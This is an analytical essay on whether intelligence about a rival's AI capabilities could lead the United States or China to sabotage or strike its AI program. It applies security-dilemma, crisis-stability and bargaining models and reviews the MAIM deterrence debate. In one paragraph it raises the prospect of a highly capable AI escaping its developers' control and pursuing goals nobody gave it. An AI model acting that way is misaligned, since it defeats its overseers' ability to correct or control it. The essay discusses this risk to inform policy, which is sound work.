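# Could Evidence of Dangerous AI Capabilities Trigger a Preemptive Attack Between States?

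## The question and the ideas it rests on

States have occasionally attacked a rival's weapons program before it produced a weapon. Scholars and defense analysts now ask whether a government could likewise sabotage or bomb a rival's AI program out of fear, after seeing signs that the program is close to a dangerous capability. No government is publicly known to have done this. The discussion centers on the United States and China, which lead the field and both have nuclear weapons. It focuses on two levels of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them.

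Suppose an intelligence service tells its government about an unreleased model at a laboratory in a rival country. The model can break into most computer networks, or perhaps do the work of AI researchers without human help. The service is confident about the capability but knows little about how the rival intends to use it. Such a report is a warning sign, which here means any evidence one state obtains that a rival's AI program has reached, or is near, a dangerous capability. What would the government's leaders fear, and what could they do?

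### What the leaders might fear

The most immediate fear is that a rival will use its model to attack. A model that can break into most networks could give the rival access to the systems that run power grids, banks and military command. Nuclear powers also worry about losing second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a state that knows where its opponent's nuclear weapons are can strike them with much less risk of retaliation, and that fast autonomous weapons might also knock out command and control. Knowing this, the opponent moves closer to hair-trigger alert and has to take ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

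Leaders could instead fear that a rival would come to dominate them permanently. The rival might do nothing hostile for years while its lead in AI grew into a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it impose its will on all other states and keep that position. Leaders with this fear would find a model that automates AI research more alarming than one that breaks into networks, because each generation of systems would help build the next. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that states would readily go to war over AI. But they think a government might risk even nuclear war rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, especially if it could see that this self-reinforcing process had begun.

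This fear combines a belief about capability with a belief about intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could lower the risk of preventive war, focuses on intentions. It argues that greater confidence that a dominant America would not trample them might alone keep adversaries from attacking. The belief about capability can also be challenged. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and sometimes it could fail to do so.

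Finally, the leaders might fear that the rival will lose control of its own system. Rendall and colleagues regard this as the one danger of an AI race that has no precedent in earlier arms races. A system far more capable than people could pursue goals that nobody meant to give it, and laboratories in a hurry have reason to skimp on safety. A government with this fear might want to stop a program even if it fully trusted the rival's intentions. But the rival would also suffer if it lost control, so a convincing warning might persuade it to stop without an attack. A warning seems much less likely to work when the fear is that the rival will become dominant, since the rival would gain from dominance.

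### Preemptive and preventive attack

A preemptive attack, in the strict sense, is one that a state launches because it believes the enemy is about to strike. A preventive attack is one that a state launches when no enemy attack is imminent, to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The usual textbook example of preemption is Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai. The usual example of prevention is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor that might have contributed to a weapon years later. Lawyers and strategists broadly accept preemption as a form of self-defense, but preventive attack is far more controversial because the attacker still has time to try something else.

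Fear that a rival is about to use its AI to attack leads to preemptive attack, while fear that the rival will gain permanent dominance leads to preventive attack. Fear that the rival will lose control of its AI also leads to preventive attack, since no enemy is about to strike, but the fit is looser because the attacker would be trying to stop an accident rather than a rise in power.

The intelligence report in the example would not justify preemption by itself, because it describes a capability and contains no sign of an order to use it. To preempt in the strict sense, the leaders would need more, such as evidence that the rival's armed forces had prepared an operation with the model. Without that, an attack would be preventive whatever the government called it, and governments have a motive to say "preemptive" because it sounds more respectable. The former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger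 made this complaint about his own country in *The Rules on Preventive Force*, noting that American strategic doctrine does not really deal with preemption as people commonly define it.

### The security dilemma

None of these fears requires that the rival be aggressive. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of why. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the absence of any world authority that could enforce agreements between states. In that condition, many of the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that both arm or act out of fear. This is the security dilemma. Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy put German trade and colonies at its mercy. When Germany built a fleet of its own, the British foreign secretary concluded that it could only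 be a weapon against Britain. (Jervis thinks he was half right.)

The dilemma is worse when a state would lose a great deal if it trusted a rival that then cheated. Jervis argues that a country that can survive a surprise need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. He illustrates this with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought that the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps could look at the same evidence about Soviet progress and still disagree about whether to wait for more. A government that believes AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage is in the supporters' position, because that belief implies that a state that falls behind cannot recover.

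Two further variables determine how strongly the dilemma operates. One is whether offense or defense has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy and take than to protect and hold. The other is whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Jervis combines them into four possible worlds:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states behave like aggressors, and crises turn into wars. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists but is milder, and states can often be safe together. Most periods of history resemble this. |
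| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, whose preparations give warning. | Doubly stable. One example is a pair of nuclear powers that rely on missile submarines neither can find. |

In 1914, trenches and machine guns in fact gave the defense an overwhelming advantage, so Europe could have been in the safest of the four worlds if its leaders had understood this. They believed instead that attackers had the advantage, and acted on that belief. A mistaken view of what AI can do might be dangerous in the same way.

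The second variable is a problem for AI because its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them, and a data center looks much the same from outside in either case. There is no agreement on the first variable, whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Rendall and colleagues collect warnings that AI could favor attackers, for instance by helping to design biological weapons or locate submarines and mobile missile launchers. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent.

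For the United States and China, nuclear weapons matter to this question as much as AI does. Jervis treats secure second-strike forces as equivalent to a defensive advantage because the victim of a nuclear attack can't block it but can destroy the attacker in return, so neither side gains by striking first. The two countries therefore start from a fairly safe position. AI makes it less safe to the extent that it threatens those forces or leaders think it does.

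### Crisis stability and the fear of surprise

Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed it in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. The paper later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). Schelling begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to, and so on.

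Schelling wanted to know whether this spiral could trap two people who calculate calmly. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth *h*, suffering one is worth −*h*, and if both attack at once each gets 0. Each side also has some known probability *P* of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality or because it secretly prefers war. A state that waits can expect (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. A state that attacks can expect (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is better as long as

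*P* < 1 − *h*.

If a state values a successful surprise attack half as much as peace, it should wait unless it puts the chance of being attacked above 50 percent. If it values a successful surprise attack nine tenths as much as peace, that threshold falls to 10 percent.

Contrary to what the burglar story suggests, when calculating players know both probabilities, each side's fear does not keep increasing the other's. Both sides attack if the original danger is large enough to make one of them attack. Otherwise, the endless layers of "he thinks I think" add nothing to the danger.

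Schelling does find a spiral once he drops the assumption that both sides are perfectly calm, or keeps it but assumes their information is unreliable. A warning system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse, and with a given budget a state can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A state that feels more threatened will sensibly demand less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has good reason to lower its own standard of proof. Both sides behave reasonably at each step, but the danger rises for both. Oddly, a state can therefore make itself safer by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or by visibly giving up some of its own ability to attack by surprise.

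Schelling's model applies fairly directly to AI when governments fear imminent use. *h* would rise if an AI system could disable an opponent's forces in one strike, or if one strike could end an AI program. Evidence about an AI program is also likely to be ambiguous, which puts both governments in the position of the seagull watchers. But the model assumes that peace keeps its value. A government that fears a rival will dominate it permanently expects peace to be worth less every year. The rival's assurances may not help, because a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength (the commitment problem). Such a government could be tempted to attack even without a crisis or any fear of a surprise attack.

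### What a government could do

The mildest response to the intelligence report is to become harder to hurt. Researchers at RAND propose such a strategy, called "AGI Rideout," in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to stop the adversary's program. A government could also step up its spying to learn more or to catch up. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Export controls go further. They slow a rival by denying it the advanced chips and chipmaking machines it needs.

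More severe actions do deliberate damage. Covert sabotage would corrupt or disable part of the program while the attacker denied any role. An open cyberattack would do similar harm but leave no doubt about who was responsible. The most extreme option is a military strike on data centers or other facilities. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, but this was an attack on an enemy's infrastructure in a conflict already under way, not an attempt to stop an AI program.

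In this report, escalation begins with deliberate damage, whether through covert sabotage, open cyberattack or military strikes. Spying and export controls do not count, although both can deepen the security dilemma. In practice, spying and sabotage can be hard to tell apart. An intruder who wants to copy a model may enter the network in the same way as one who wants to ruin it, so a victim who discovers the intrusion early cannot know the intruder's aim.

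Some analysts want to make the threat of such damage a policy. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in 2025, states would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The state that is ahead would also face pressure to act. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, ask whether states might go to war to deny others the advantages of AGI or to secure those advantages for themselves. CNAS wants the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which suggests that specialists in Washington consider the question serious and still open.

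### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States is ahead in AI, though estimates of its lead vary. In September 2026, the Associated Press report *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) described China as rapidly catching up despite American restrictions on its access to chips, and quoted an academic specialist who called the gap "narrow and fragile." *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, the smallest on record. A month later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in performance can take many months to close.

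Either way, the lead is short enough that both governments can imagine it shifting from one country to the other. The American and Chinese industries are also structured differently. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies against a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. If that is right, damaging any one Chinese laboratory would probably achieve little, while a rival of the United States would have fewer leading companies to target.

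It is less clear that both countries are racing toward the same thing. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but judges that it does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Rendall and colleagues likewise see no sign yet that China is determined to reach superintelligence first. The two governments have at least begun to discuss AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping talked about it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions.

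## What a rival could see of an AI program, and how it could misread it

Whether such fears lead to an attack depends partly on what each government can learn about the other's program. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961, when US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Some parts of an AI program can be counted as missile launchers were, but the capability that a rival fears cannot.

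### Data centers, power and chips

Data centers are the easiest part of an AI program to find. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. An analyst can estimate roughly how many chips a site can run from its power supply. This gives an upper limit on what the owner could train there, but it does not show what the chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and the owner can switch them between these jobs without any change visible from above. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outsiders cannot see inside AI laboratories. It proposes to publish how it divides its computing power, how much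 of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents.

Chip purchases give earlier notice, because a buyer needs the chips before a data center can operate, but they are just as ambiguous. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Analysts could also underestimate a program, because they might never count smuggled chips.

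### Training compute as a proxy

Analysts often reduce all this to a single number, training compute, which is the total arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. An outsider can estimate it from the hardware. If 100,000 chips each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's AI safety law SB 53. An analyst who believes that dangerous models need at least that much compute can concentrate on the few sites able to supply it.

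In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that undermine this approach. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. Anthropic now wants regulators to lower their threshold to 10²⁵, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). In the example above, a developer could reach that level in the same 29 days with 10,000 chips, so a rival would have many more sites to watch.

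People disagree about how bad this is for outside observers. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor may already be enough to train dangerous models, or may soon be. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and that the largest may well have used more. Compute is probably still a fair guide to which countries can compete at the frontier, but a government considering an attack would need to know how close a particular program is to a particular capability, and compute is a poor guide to that.

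A rival with better access could still misread an AI program. Developers train a model in two stages. It first learns to predict large amounts of text, then practices tasks and receives rewards for good answers. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage, and a lower figure is better. Laboratories rarely shared these figures until OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in late 2026, so a spy who obtained them might overestimate how much they reveal. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, yet measures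 of capability have not sped up to match. Researchers who have these figures disagree about what that means.

A developer could also distort the number deliberately. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, even though it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler ones probably exist. Larsen and colleagues also warn that a developer under a limit could keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then catch up very quickly once it chose to. A rival watching only finished models would not see those unused algorithms.

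### Released models and published results

A released model is much better evidence because outsiders can test it, but it may still surprise them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built for far less than American companies were spending. Arnold cites a report that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Part of the saving came from better algorithms, which satellite images cannot show.

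Released models also lag behind what a laboratory has. The charts that Kaplan published include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, points out that the last is well above anything Anthropic has released. Official disclosures only partly close this gap. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the company's August risk report, notes that an unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8 percent on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, against 54.8 percent for the best earlier model. Anthropic's report covered events only up to July 15, a delay that Mowshowitz writes would once have seemed fine and now seems long.

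Test scores can mislead even when they are accurate and recent. The online analysis *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* interpreted the scores of Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a sign of unusually fast progress. A commenter objected that a later model, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend, about one point above the line. Nobody could tell from Mythos Preview's scores alone whether they marked a lasting acceleration, which would leave a rival less time than it thought, or a single jump, which would change little.

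OpenAI's mathematical results show how late outsiders can learn of a capability. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. Outsiders then knew that OpenAI had a very strong unreleased model, but they learned how widely it could be applied only on October 6, when the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

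One of the withdrawn manuscripts has September 18 in its file name, which suggests that OpenAI delayed its release by less than three weeks. But the company chose to end the delay, which a secret government program would have had no reason to do. The work would also have been hard to detect from outside. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, too little to show up in a data center's electricity use. A foreign analyst who read the papers would still have had to guess what the same model could do in code-breaking or AI research.

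### People and spies

A rival sometimes hears rumors of a result before it is published. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts how two mathematicians, one employed by Anthropic, made a breakthrough on related problems on August 15. Word spread, and on September 1 OpenAI heard that two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven open problems, had been resolved. Partly in response, it set its internal model to work on all the problems still open, and four days later it had its own Navier–Stokes solution. OpenAI acted within days, partly on hearsay, and the worst consequence was a dispute over credit.

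Researchers' publications and job changes are a similar kind of evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred, correctly, that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. A government today could watch for leading AI researchers who stop publishing or move to a military laboratory. The inference would be weaker than Flyorov's, because AI companies keep many results secret for commercial reasons and researchers often change employers for money.

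Espionage can uncover what other sources miss, such as internal test scores and plans for the next model. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories remarkably lax, and Arnold thinks that China has so far benefited from this while its own laboratories are harder to penetrate. If he is right, China can check an alarming report more easily than the United States can. But stolen information can be false. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to spread disinformation that understates its progress.

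Spies may not even have a definite event to discover. CNAS allows that the emergence of AGI could be neither discrete nor observable, which would blur the phases before and after it. It advises Washington to track both the inputs to AGI and a set of performance thresholds. Thresholds would make alarms more consistent, but somebody has to choose them, and a model can pass a test without having the capability the test is supposed to measure.

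### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose that 1 in 20 rival programs is near a dangerous threshold, and that a government has an indicator that goes off for 80 percent of the programs near the threshold and 20 percent of the rest. If the indicator goes off for a program, the chance that the program is near the threshold is about 17 percent.

Many people would guess about 80 percent. Consider 100 such programs:

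| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Near the threshold** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Not near it** | 19 | 76 | 95 |
| **Total** | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Only 4 of the 23 alarms are right, or about 17 percent. In general, if *p* is the share of programs near the threshold, *s* the share of those that set off the indicator, and *f* the share of the others that do, the chance that an alarm is right is

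*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In this invented example, false alarms outnumber true ones because many more programs can cause them. Cutting *f* from 20 to 5 percent raises the chance that an alarm is right to 46 percent. So does a second alarm from an equally good indicator, provided that the two are independent. Independence is hard to achieve with AI because chip orders, construction and power use all rise together when a company expands its ordinary business. Three alarms from those sources may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

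The starting belief matters just as much. If a government already thinks that half of such programs are near the threshold, the same alarm leaves it 80 percent sure. Two agencies could therefore agree on the evidence and the quality of the indicator and still give their leaders opposite advice. Nobody has a reliable value of *p* for AI, because there is no record of past cases.

### RYAN and Able Archer

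The Soviet Union built a warning system out of weak indicators. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had Soviet intelligence officers begin watching for Western preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, in an operation called RYAN. Much of the public account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. Moscow told its London officers to watch for signs such as lights on late in government buildings and blood drives. A country about to go to war might well show both signs, but officials also work late to meet budget deadlines and blood drives also respond to ordinary shortages, so the false alarm rate was very high.

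According to Gordievsky, many of the officers did not believe that an attack was coming, but they reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as support for its fears. The reports seemed to come from many independent sources, but they were all responses to the same questionnaire.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of this and advised against raising the American alert level. The exercise ended without incident.

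Historians disagree about how great the danger was. In a 1990 review, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House, took the Soviet fear seriously and said that the United States might have unknowingly put relations on a hair trigger. The researcher Nate Jones, who helped to get that review declassified, also regards the danger as real. But the historian Simon Miles argues in a 2020 article, drawing on the archives of former Warsaw Pact states, that Soviet leaders did not mistake the exercise for preparations to attack and that the world was not on the brink of war. American analysts were also divided at the time, and a 1984 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war.

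The evidence that RYAN distorted reporting is stronger than the evidence that it nearly caused a war. The distortion alone is worrying for AI, because an agency that orders its officers to look for signs of a Chinese or American breakthrough will receive reports of them whether or not there is one.

### The observability objection and the reply

This difficulty is central to the debate over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because a threat to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance works only if each state can tell when the other is making one. Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that states can do this. Chips, computing power and data centers are incomplete proxies for progress, since new algorithms or better use of data could matter as much. Progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence services to follow. The work is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen in the United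 States. The spying needed to follow it could also cause a confrontation or help the spying state catch up.

He concludes that states could make two kinds of error. A false positive would lead to needless sabotage and perhaps retaliation, and a false negative would let a rival reach superintelligence unopposed. He also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough. (Schelling found the same kind of spiral when information is unreliable.)

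Hendrycks, one of the three people who proposed MAIM, replied with Khoja a month later. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could plausibly drive states to escalate early or by mistake. But they argue that, with or without MAIM, any race to superintelligence has this problem and intelligence services will spy on rival programs. They also think states would have time to react, because most projections put the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months or years rather than days. They want states to discuss where their limits lie, escalate in stages, and eventually verify each other's conduct.

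The reply is right that abandoning MAIM would not give Washington a better view of Chinese laboratories, but it is less convincing as an answer to the objection itself. Large data centers and weak laboratory security make a program easier to damage, and weak security also makes it easier to spy on, but neither guarantees that analysts will judge the program correctly. The clearest limit that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. Satellite photographs cannot show whether a laboratory is working this way. Anthropic proposes to publish a similar quantity because outsiders cannot see it.

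Their suggestion for resolving doubt has a similar weakness. They write that if a state protects its program against sabotage and refuses transparency despite repeated warnings, others will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. But a frightened state that has no wish to dominate anyone might do the same, especially after its rivals had threatened to sabotage its program, as in Jervis's security dilemma. Threats could therefore lead states to reveal less about their programs, even though the policy depends on rivals being able to see them.

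### Which errors favor attack and which favor delay

A government is more likely to attack if it overestimates how advanced a rival's AI program is or how soon the program will take its next step. It could do so by counting related indicators as independent, or by assuming the worst about the weeks that its latest intelligence doesn't cover. Underestimating the rival makes delay more likely, at least at first. A government that misses a new algorithm, or believes a rival that understates its progress, will see no reason to act. If it later discovers the deception, it may distrust every reassuring sign that follows.

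The two kinds of error do not carry equal weight, because leaders also consider how much they would lose from each. Suppose a state loses *C* by attacking, whether or not the alarm is right, and loses *L* by waiting if the alarm is right and nothing if it is wrong. If an attack would certainly succeed and leaders must decide at once, attacking has the smaller expected loss when the chance that the alarm is right exceeds *C*/*L*. After the 17 percent alarm, that requires *L* to be nearly six times *C*. A government that expects its rival to dominate it permanently might believe it faces a loss that large, and could then attack even while thinking it was probably mistaken about the rival's program.

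Each simplification in that calculation leaves out a reason to wait. Sabotage might fail or miss a copy of the model. A rival near the threshold might never turn its technology into dominance. More evidence might arrive next month, which makes waiting valuable if an attack will still be possible then. *C* could also be enormous if the rival has nuclear weapons. The belief that no time is left is the one most likely to override these reasons, and it is also one of the hardest to check from outside the program.

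Fear of missing a real breakthrough can also lead to attack because, as Schelling noted, a threatened government settles for weaker evidence. Suppose it loosens the indicator in the earlier example so that it catches 95 percent of real breakthroughs but also goes off in half of the cases without one. The government now misses fewer breakthroughs, but only about 9 percent of its alarms are correct.

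A false alarm could lead to a buildup rather than violence. When Americans overestimated Soviet missile forces in the late 1950s, the US government responded mainly by building more missiles. A government that overestimates a rival's AI might likewise spend more on its own program, and the rival would then see new data centers and large chip orders.

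## Models of rising power and early attack

A government comparing the losses from attacking and from waiting also needs to consider what deal its rival might offer. A state that is about to become much stronger has good reason to avoid an attack while it is still vulnerable, and it could offer concessions to prevent one. Political scientists use formal models of war to work out when such concessions would be enough. They built most of these models to explain ordinary wars and nuclear proliferation, but the reasoning also applies to AI.

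### Why war is a puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an example in which two players must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so neither should accept less than that. But any split that gives both more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. Such splits exist because a fight would destroy $40 that the players could otherwise share.

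Suppose that a state would win a war with probability *p*, and that the war would cost it *c* and its rival *r*, both measured as shares of whatever is at stake. The state should accept any peaceful share above *p* − *c*, and the rival should be willing to leave it any share below *p* + *r*. As long as war costs something, both sides prefer any deal between those limits to fighting. An explanation of an attack therefore has to show why the two governments missed such a deal, as well as why the attacker expected to gain.

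Fearon finds two explanations for war convincing, one of which is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders refused to compromise because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan understood the strength of both armies much better, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined Japan's plan. A state whose AI system could break into military networks would have a similar problem, because demonstrating this ability would show the opponent what to repair.

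The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a state may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to a deal. This also explains many disputes over prizes that seem indivisible, as supremacy in AI might. Fearon points out that states can usually divide a prize indirectly, by paying each other or by drawing lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that even when the prize is indivisible, both sides can prefer some agreement to war but lack a way to make each other abide by it.

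### How the commitment problem leads to attack

A state that expects to be much stronger next year can prevent an attack now only by giving its rival at least as much as the rival could expect from fighting. It can hand over some of this immediately. If that is not enough, it must promise the rest for later, but by next year it will be strong enough to break its promises. Both sides know this, so the rival attacks before the state grows stronger.

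In Fearon's model, preventive war can occur even when neither state is greedy and both understand each other's motives and agree about their relative strength. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing military power and what it would mean for their ally Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Even if Russia had wanted to promise restraint there, nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

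A state is "declining" if its relative power is about to fall, however strong it is now. China would be declining if the United States were about to pull far ahead in AI. The United States would be declining if it had a large lead that China was about to erase.

### When attack beats the best possible deal

Powell expresses this reasoning as an inequality. A simplified version can be derived from a model in which the two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and a war settles the division for good. The declining state would win a war with probability *p* today and *p′* after the shift in power. The future has weight *d*, between 0 and 1, and the present has weight 1 − *d*.

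If the declining state attacks now, it can expect *p* − *c*, both today and in the future.

If the declining state waits, the most the rising state can give it today is the whole prize, which is worth 1 and has weight 1 − *d*.

After the shift, the rising state could expect 1 − *p′* − *r* from fighting, so it would break any promise that left it with less. The declining state can therefore count on at most the remainder, *p′* + *r*, which has weight *d*.

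So the declining state attacks if

*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p′* + *r*).

Suppose its odds today are even (*p* = 0.5), war would cost each side a tenth of the stakes (*c* = *r* = 0.1), and the future has a weight of 0.9. The result then depends on how far its odds will fall and on what an attack would cost:

| | Value of attacking now | Value of the best deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Odds fall to 0.05** | 0.40 | 0.235 | Attack |
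| **Odds fall to 0.4** | 0.40 | 0.55 | Peace |
| **Odds fall to 0.05, but attacking costs 0.4** | 0.10 | 0.235 | Peace |

In the first case, the declining state would attack even if the rising state gave up the whole prize today. With these numbers, the declining state gains from attacking only if *p′* is below about 0.23, so it must expect to lose more than half of its chance of winning.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the odds fell from 0.5 to 0.05 in ten equal steps, one per period, the condition for attack would not be met at any step, because the rising state could make up for each small loss with concessions. The risk of attack therefore depends heavily on whether the step from automated AI research to superintelligence would take days or years. A rising state could also slow its own rise or share some of the gains. Fearon notes that European powers that gained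 territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive to attack them.

The third case shows the possible effect of nuclear retaliation. If attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.4, peace is better even though the odds will fall sharply. But a government might expect retaliation for a missile strike and not for deniable sabotage, so nuclear weapons may protect an AI program better against open war than against covert damage.

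Nuclear weapons could also limit what the declining state stands to lose. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not let its owner safely disarm or conquer a well-prepared nuclear power. If so, such a power could still secure a tolerable settlement after losing the AI race, and *p′* + *r* would stay fairly high. Mueller objects in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. The values in the inequality are therefore best read as the leaders' estimates.

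The inequality also assumes that the rising state makes the best offer it could credibly keep. In Fearon's model, the stronger state sets the terms and gives its rival no more than the rival could get by fighting. If the declining state's odds of winning fall only to 0.4, it can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 after the shift. Waiting is then worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, while attacking is worth 0.40, so a modest shift that looked safe now leads to attack. No credible deal can prevent an attack when the inequality holds, but even when it fails, the rising state may offer too little to keep the peace.

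### When an attack might fail or only buy time

The theory's least realistic assumption for AI is that war permanently settles the division. If an attacker bombed a data center or corrupted a model, the target country's researchers would keep their knowledge and could rebuild. The theory also does not explain how fighting that both states survive would solve a commitment problem, since the damaged state can recover and will be no easier to trust.

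The simplest correction is to let the attack fail. Suppose it stops the program with probability *s*, in which case the attacker fights at today's odds of 0.5. If it fails, the rival completes the program and the attacker fights at odds of 0.05. The attack costs 0.1 either way. It beats the best deal in the first case of the table if

0.5*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*) − 0.1 > 0.235,

which means that *s* must be above about 63 percent. An attacker who had missed a second copy of the model could easily fall short of that.

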